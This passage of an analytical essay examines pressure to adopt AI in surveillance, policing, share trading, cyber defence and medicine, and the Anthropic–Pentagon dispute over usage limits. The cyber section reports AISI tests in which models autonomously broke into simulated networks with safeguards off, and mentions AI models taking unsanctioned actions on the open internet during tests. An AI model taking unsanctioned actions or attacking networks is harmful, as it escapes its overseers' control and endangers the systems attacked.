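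The timing of imports again suggests that political control is a motive. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, its chance of importing surveillance AI from China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The economists found no such rise in mature democracies, or in imports from the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the lowest is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

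When AI surveillance is cheap to supply, it can spread even among governments that are not rivals. Once Chinese police have paid for much of a system's development, selling another copy costs the developer little. A foreign government can then adopt the system without training engineers or collecting data, so it needs less of a motive to do so.

It is unclear how much of the trade low prices explain. The median Chinese deal was worth 22.5 million dollars and the median deal from elsewhere 21.5 million, but Beraja and colleagues knew the value of only about 5 per cent of deals and did not know how much equipment each one covered. They could not test whether Beijing subsidised the exports, though countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy. Buyers may care more that the product is ready and that Chinese police have already used it against unrest.

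Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. The sample is so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. These governments also bought more Chinese arms in years of unrest, so AI was probably only part of a wider effort to stay in power.

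One seller's refusal does little to stop this trade. Three of the 23 American exporters have restricted such sales, the first in 2018, but Chinese exports were already going disproportionately to autocracies before then.

### Limits in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, restricts live facial recognition by police. Since February 2025 they may not identify people at a distance, in real time and in public places, except for three purposes:

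- to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to locate suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and they must stop and delete the data if the request is rejected. Police can use the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and that law may be stricter than the Act. The Act allows retrospective searches but classifies them as high-risk, so they require testing, records and human oversight.

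The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act therefore limits AI use in ordinary policing, where no rival forces governments to adopt it, but not in espionage and defence, where governments do compete. If police use a national-security system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies, but a government that describes protesters as a threat to national security could try to claim the exclusion.

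European governments accepted these limits while China was building and exporting the technology without them. That is evidence against strong inevitability in policing, though the ban is too recent for anyone to know whether it would survive a wave of terrorist attacks.

### American bans and their repeal

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Coda Story reports that Boston, Portland, Oakland and Jackson, Mississippi, followed.

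Some of these restrictions did not last. Homicide reports in New Orleans rose 67 per cent over two years, and the police superintendent asked the city council to repeal a ban that had taken effect the year before. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) also described increased lobbying by developers. The council loosened its ban in the summer of 2022, and Virginia ended its year-old ban on local police use that July.

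Neither Virginia nor New Orleans went back to unlimited use. Virginia required tools to score at least 98 per cent in a federal accuracy test, with little variation between demographic groups. Carrier Management (2022) reported that the state also barred real-time surveillance and did not let police use a match as probable cause for a warrant. The Security Industry Association, the vendors' trade body, noted in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing on Use of* (2022) that New Orleans also kept its ban on using the technology for surveillance.

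Fear of crime led New Orleans and Virginia to undo their bans, even though no rival was overtaking them. Both could adopt the technology within months of changing their minds because they could buy finished products. New Orleans seems to have gained little from the change. A year after its police began searching under the new rules, Politico's *‘Wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist’* found that searches had rarely led to arrests and that police had used them disproportionately on Black people.

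Bans can also be hard to verify. When Boston passed its ban on facial recognition, the city claimed its police had never used the technology, but documents obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union showed that detectives had used it many times.

### Britain's expansion

The EU's rules do not bind Britain, where police use of live facial recognition has grown quickly. By May 2026, 13 forces in England and Wales were using it, and London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 1.7 million faces in the first four months of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Will Scotland be the first nation to pass primary legislation covering live*. In April the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Met's policy. The Met plans to put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

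On 4 November the UK government announced a law to govern police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Police will have to believe that wanted people could be in an area before they scan it. A new watchdog will be able to ask a court to stop forces that break the rules. The government has also paid to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

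Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said it would catch many more criminals if officers made the final decision and independent oversight was in place. The Metropolitan Police's best evidence comes from Croydon, in south London, where a six-month trial of fixed cameras led to 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, which produced one false alert, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.

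Civil-liberties groups object to scanning people who are not suspected of anything. Twelve of them want the law to limit live scanning to serious crimes, threats to life, and searches for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. They also want a judge or independent authority to approve each deployment, and a ban on police scanning people at protests, schools or places of worship. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* describes these proposals, which are close to the European rules. *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live* (Collings, 2026) reported that some of the same groups also asked police in Nottinghamshire to drop a planned rollout in August 2026.

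The number of people police scan for each arrest varies widely. The Hampshire and Suffolk figures below are from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

Table 5. Live facial recognition by three English forces

| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
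| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, one year to October 2026 | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |

Two of Suffolk's four arrests came during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts. Croydon may have more wanted people, but the gap between Croydon and Suffolk suggests that a force could scan only in a few promising places and still make most of the arrests.

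### Crime with and without facial recognition

Arrests do not show whether a place became safer. The Met reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 per cent. The Home Office gave no figures for a similar area without cameras. Officers were also present whenever the cameras were running, and patrols can deter crime on their own. One study found that police guards reduced car theft by about 75 per cent.

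The most favourable research is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in crime in cities that adopted facial recognition with the change over the same period in cities that had not. Homicide and other serious violence fell after adoption, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow. If the result is right, banning police use of facial recognition could lead to more deaths.

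But cities choose when to adopt facial recognition, and a city that buys it may also be hiring detectives or installing cameras. The reductions were largest in the cities that adopted earliest, and the researchers concluded that the benefits grow with time. Early software was much less accurate than today's, though, so those cities may have differed in some other way.

Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) studied 1,136 American cities in 2016 and, unlike the 268-city study, linked facial recognition to higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. Their data cover a single year, so they could not compare cities before and after adoption. The studies may also disagree because the 268-city result on disparities covered only violent offences.

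Bans on facial recognition also help test whether it reduces crime. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared crime in Massachusetts towns with and without bans, and in 14 American cities before and after their bans. Most types of crime showed no significant change. Property damage tended to rise after a ban and vehicle theft tended to fall, but the thesis tested so many types of crime that one or two such results could be chance. Another student thesis, by Gao, compared Chicago with Milwaukee and found no link between facial recognition and homicide, robbery or assault.

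The Massachusetts bans began between June 2019 and December 2021, when the pandemic was also changing crime. Towns that had rarely used the software had little to lose by banning it, so the thesis is a poor guide to what London would lose. The studies do not settle whether caution leads to more crime. The one study that suggests it leads to much more is also the one whose result could most easily be explained by other things cities do when they adopt the software.

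### Wrongful arrests

The known harms fall on particular people. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a retrospective facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest, and acknowledged that bias in the technology may have played a part.

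A facial recognition search returns the faces most like the suspect's, so even a wrong match will usually look convincing. This is a problem for Basu's argument that an officer makes the final decision.

Critics often quote error rates of 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, as Taliaferro does. Those figures come from a 2018 test of software that guessed whether a face was male or female, which is a different task from identifying someone. The best current systems show very small differences between groups. But police do not always use the best systems, and in August 2026 Britain's data-protection regulator raised concerns about demographic differences in an algorithm that police use for retrospective searches.

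The legal scholar Jane Bambauer argues that objections about privacy and racial bias probably fail a "Compared to what?" test. This is a fair challenge, because eyewitnesses also pick out innocent people and unsolved crimes have victims. It is stronger for a search after a murder than for scanning a shopping street, where the alternative is usually not to check most passersby at all. Scanning crowds can also discourage lawful protest, and the Chinese data suggest that facial recognition can do this when a government wants it to.

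Detroit still uses facial recognition, but much less often. Three people sued the city after being misidentified, and a settlement in 2024 led to stricter rules. Police ran nine searches in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023, and at least six concerned murders or serious assaults, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. One critic told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero.

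Scotland's police do not yet use live facial recognition and do not expect a detailed business case for it before 2027. Brian Plastow, who oversees police use of biometrics there, says the technology is "nowhere near as effective as the police claim it is". If he is wrong, Scotland can buy software that English forces have already tested on millions of people. In the meantime, live facial recognition in Croydon does not make Glasgow less safe unless wanted people move north to avoid it.

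## Adoption pressure in finance, cyber defence and medicine

Scotland's police can wait to adopt live facial recognition because hardly anyone gains from their delay. In share trading and cyber security, rivals or attackers do gain from a delay, often very quickly. Hospitals also compete, but slowly, and one regulator decides which medical devices any of them may buy. Comparing these fields helps show how much the pressure to adopt depends on how fast an opponent moves and how much it depends on whether an authority can set rules for everyone.

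### The speed race in share trading

Until the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and some firms compete mainly on how fast their machines react. This race began with programs far simpler than modern AI, but it is a useful precedent because economists have measured its cost.

Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, so that the share is now worth £10.02. The firm sends the exchange a message withdrawing its offer, while rivals who saw the same jump send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the outcome depends only on whose message arrives first. If a rival's does, the firm loses 2p on every share it sells.

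Suppose that two equally fast firms share £10 million a year from such races, and that faster equipment costs £3 million. A firm that upgrades alone wins every race and keeps £7 million, while its rival gets nothing. If both upgrade, they split the winnings again and keep £2 million each. Upgrading is better whatever the other firm does, so both end up with £2 million instead of £5 million. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma.

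The races are hard to see in ordinary market data, which leave out the messages that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. They found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest shares. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and earned about £2. But races made up about a fifth of trading, and the researchers estimated that 5 billion dollars a year was at stake in the world's share markets and that ending the races would cut what investors pay to trade by about 17 per cent.

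Slower firms stayed in the market, however. Traders outside the six fastest firms supplied 58 per cent of the offers that others took in races. They expect to lose those races, but Aquilina and colleagues show that they can break even by setting prices that cover the losses. So even in a true prisoner's dilemma, a competitor that holds back may survive if it can pass on the cost, which here falls on investors.

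A regulator could end the race for trading speed, though it may choose not to. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Cramton, Budish and Shim, proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. Being a millionth of a second faster would then almost never matter. Major exchanges had not adopted these batch auctions by the time of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). They sell fast data feeds and space beside their computers, which may make them reluctant to change.

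### Two accidents and a common pause

Regulators acted sooner on accidents. On 6 May 2010, a Kansas investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

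The fall spread to individual shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, and its futures counterpart counted more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by over 60 per cent from those moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for 100,000 dollars, the SEC reported, although the main indices closed only about 3 per cent down. In Chicago, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the index contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover.

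Before the Flash Crash, an exchange could halt trading in a share, but other exchanges could carry on. Some kept trading on the afternoon of the crash, at much lower prices, so a cautious exchange lost business without stopping the fall. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* describes later rules that paused trading in a share on every American market if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. No exchange could then gain by ignoring a pause. In May 2012 the SEC also approved limits on how far a share's price could move at once (Nazareth 2012, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*). It lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent to 7, 13 and 20 per cent (WatersTechnology, *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*).

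The trading company Knight Capital lost far more through haste or carelessness than most traders lose by being slow. It had left a faulty, unused function in its software since 2005. In July 2012, while preparing to join a new New York Stock Exchange programme, it installed new code incorrectly, which activated the old function. On 1 August its system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars on the trades it made in 45 minutes. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight needed a rescue after the loss and merged with a competitor. The SEC (2013) also fined it 12 million dollars for breaking a 2010 rule that required controls on automated orders.

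Financial regulators now have a related worry about AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might make the same trades at the same time and deepen a crisis. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach, and asked for stress tests designed around AI. Trading halts should still help, since a price limit works the same way whatever kind of program moved the price. They do much less about an AI system that unfairly refuses loans, because those refusals don't move prices.

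### Attackers who need no permission

A bank can rely on its competitors to obey a trading halt, but nobody can halt criminals or hostile intelligence services. Most of the public evidence about what AI could do for them comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models by letting them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI thinks would occupy a human expert for 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version had finished it in six of ten and had also captured a second network that defeated its predecessor, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

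Those networks were small and undefended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for about $168,000, less than the cost of a small team of experts.

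Real networks may be harder to capture. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, said the results were not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many cyber tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. But attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department.

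Rules on AI companies will not keep these tools from attackers for long. The Decoder reported that on The Last Ones, models that anyone can download and run were only about seven months behind the leading closed models. Running a test with one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for the same test with an Anthropic model.

### Finding flaws and acting on them

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's argument that a defender must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. That comparison is too simple, since a software maker has the source code and one repair can protect millions of users. But the defender must deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one. If a program has ten flaws and an attacker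 has an even chance of finding each, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the defender first finds and repairs each flaw with a probability of 90 per cent, the attacker's chance of success falls to 40 per cent, so searching helps the defender greatly but does not make the program safe.

The early results are good. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in a version of Firefox, compared with 22 found in an earlier version with an older model, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. British pilot schemes helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). AISI spent two weeks searching a test copy of its research platform and found a fault that would have let intruders impersonate other users. In each case, people could check a finding before changing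 anything.

It is much riskier to let AI act on a live system without supervision. Suppose that an alarm is genuine with probability *p*, that acting at once instead of waiting for a person would prevent damage *D*, and that a mistaken response would cause disruption *C*. Automatic action is worthwhile if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake wastes an hour's work, so a security team can automate that step even if most alarms are false. Shutting down a hospital's records system could harm patients, so the alarm would need to be much more reliable. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, discussing a British plan for a national "Cyber Shield" of defensive agents, told Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in places like hospitals the wrong response "can be as disruptive as the attack itself".

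Attackers can use AI agents more freely than defenders because they do not mind breaking things, which Dave Chismon of the NCSC called an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He wants defenders to automate the least risky actions first, especially those that only advise a person, and thinks researchers still have to prove that supposedly safe actions are safe. The agents themselves can also be dangerous. In August 2026, the NCSC called for real-time oversight after AI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during tests.

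Defenders can meet much of the pressure on them without AI. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In April, the British government wrote to businesses recommending the same precautions against AI threats as against ordinary attacks (techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). But Haigh now wants organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. Few will manage that by hand if AI finds hundreds of flaws, so organisations face real pressure to automate finding and repairing them, even where there is less pressure to automate the response to attacks.

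### Why hospitals can wait

Hospitals have no opponent studying their defences, and a patient's disease does not progress faster because another hospital has bought better software. Hospitals do compete for patients, staff and money, but licensing limits how far one can get ahead. In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for spotting tumours on scans must first get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. No hospital can buy the product before then, so a cautious hospital does not fall behind a less careful one.

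Requiring FDA authorisation slows the adoption of medical AI less than one might expect. By July 2025 the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had passed 1,200, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most were authorised because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, which often requires no new trial on patients. Liability also slows adoption by doctors. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that American malpractice law generally protects doctors who follow standard care, which discourages them from acting on unusual advice from a machine. If using AI became standard care, the same law would put pressure on doctors to adopt it.

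Software that needs no regulatory approval has spread faster. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, usually fall outside the FDA's rules on devices. Within about 14 months, 7,260 doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California had used them in about 2.5 million consultations. The group estimated that the scribes saved nearly 15,800 hours of writing, or about 22 seconds per consultation. Many doctors liked them, but a group that waited a year to adopt them would have missed only a small saving of time.

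Breast screening offers better evidence of what slow adopters lose. American clinics quickly adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection after the FDA approved it in 1998 and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the technology and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups, although the technology was costing more than 400 million dollars a year. Patients at clinics that held back were therefore no worse off, though the clinics missed the extra payments.

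A Swedish trial of modern AI, with more than 100,000 women, had a different result. Radiologists working with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings, often the dangerous ones, were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. If the benefit is real, some women are diagnosed later when a screening service is slow to adopt AI. The service may not lose any patients to a competitor, because women usually attend the service that invites them. Weak competitive pressure can therefore allow a hospital to be careful, but also to wait too long.

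### Speed and authority

Table 6. What delay costs in three fields

| Field | How soon an opponent can exploit delay | Who can bind the competitors | What a slow adopter loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Millionths of a second | Regulators and exchanges | Races, at a cost it can partly pass on |
| Cyber defence | Hours or days | Nobody who can bind attackers | Data, money or working systems |
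| Medicine | Months or years, if at all | Licensing authorities | Some revenue or staff time, and perhaps patients' health |

The pressure is strongest in cyber defence, where opponents act quickly and ignore the rules, and weakest in licensed medicine. The three fields differ in too many ways to prove that speed and regulatory authority explain this, but comparisons within a field suggest the same explanation. American exchanges had the same computers before and after 2010, but pausing trading no longer gave competitors an advantage once they all had to pause. In medicine, AI scribes spread quickly where they needed no licence, although they were also less dangerous and easier to install than diagnostic software.

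A regulator can protect cautious actors only from competitors it has power over. The SEC could stop trading on every American exchange but not in London. The FDA can make American hospitals wait without losing them many patients, because few people go abroad for a scan. Rival armies have no common regulator, so an air defence crew is in much the same position as a network defender. A headquarters choosing planning software has as much time as a hospital, but no licensing body can make its rivals wait too.

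## What happens to companies that refuse military or surveillance uses

When an AI company turns down military or police work, no licensing body requires its competitors to wait, so they can take the work and gain the money and experience that come with it. If the third premise holds for companies, those that refuse should lose so much that they either give in or leave the market. Several large American companies have refused such work since 2018, and one of them has spent most of 2026 in court over its refusal.

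### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 Google started supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company announced it would not renew the contract. Within days its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cyber security and training.

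Leaving Maven cost Google little at the time. The contract was reportedly worth at least 9 million dollars, and leaked emails showed executives hoping for as much as 250 million a year. Even the larger figure was under 0.2 per cent of the 137 billion dollars in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2018. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to 10 billion dollars, partly because the work might conflict with its principles and partly because it lacked some security certifications. But in December 2022, while its pledge not to build weapons was still in force, Google won a share of the replacement contract, worth up to 9 billion dollars among four companies.

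Google removed its pledge on AI weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. Hassabis had signed a 2015 open letter against an arms race in autonomous weapons. Google's new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer rule out weapons or any kind of surveillance.

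Hassabis and Manyika gave competition as their reason, but they named no contract that Google had lost because of the pledge. Alphabet's revenue had more than doubled while the pledge was in force. But OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. Google may have feared being left out of a growing market, which is a weaker pressure than the third premise describes.

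### Three pauses on facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, three companies stopped selling facial recognition to American police within four days of one another. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software, to give Congress time to pass a law. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

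Congress passed no such law, and in 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. These commitments have limits. In 2023 IBM signed a contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system did not support mass surveillance. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, though Amazon said this did not break its pause.

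The pauses had little effect on American police, because specialist companies already supplied most of their facial recognition software. One of them, Clearview AI, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. The pauses also cost the three companies little. CNBC reported in 2020 that facial recognition brought IBM little revenue, and that Amazon had only a few publicly known police customers. The same promise would have cost a specialist such as Clearview most of its business.

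Microsoft's pause has outlasted the local bans that Virginia and New Orleans reversed in 2022, perhaps because the company did not answer to voters and had little to gain from ending the pause.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic built a version for them called Claude Gov. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed and mostly undisputed history. Defence officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.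 The company could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military asked Claude Gov to do, or alter or switch off a model it had already delivered.

That autumn, while discussing a wider rollout on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei wrote to Michael that tests had shown Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that lawmakers never considered. Anthropic has also called mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

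Pentagon officials answered that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. They also doubted that they could rely on Anthropic in a crisis. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the episode made him wonder whether the company would make its software stop working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Thayer (2026) sided with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a military supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses.

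Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

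Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

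### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws involved have separate routes of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders later that month and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

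The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, but the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that a defence system might then "fail to engage" when commanders expected it to. He also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

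Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and concluded that the word means something deliberately subversive. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

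The majority reasonably worried about reliability, since a commander needs to know that a tool will work, but the evidence that Anthropic would make Claude fail was thin. The majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. One that Lin examined arose at a public health agency using the commercial version. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also raised the unpredictability of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Such unpredictability is a reason to be careful with every supplier's models, including those that replaced Claude.

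On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The full court had not decided two days later, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling removed the much wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

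### Who took the work

Competitors took on the work in each of these cases. Palantir took over much of Maven after Google left. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, though the system now does far more than Google's software did. Poland agreed on 27 November 2026 to pay about $300 million to use the system for five years, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Its defence minister said no European supplier could offer the same capabilities. A refusal by Palantir might therefore have delayed Poland more than Google's refusal delayed the United States.

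When Trump issued his order against Anthropic, its competitors already had agreements with the Pentagon. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI each had one worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of the order.

OpenAI says its deal lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. These limits resemble Anthropic's two, but Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law, while OpenAI's limit on weapons largely repeats rules the military already had to follow. In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not neutral, but Hegseth's January memorandum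 required "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, so no supplier had much room to negotiate.

A government with four suppliers will probably find one that agrees. If each had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. Even if each were 80 per cent likely to refuse, the chance would be only 41 per cent. In practice their decisions affect one another, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies. Employees can press their companies to refuse. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, but their employers kept selling to the Pentagon. An agreement among the companies to refuse might break competition law.

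### What refusal cost Anthropic

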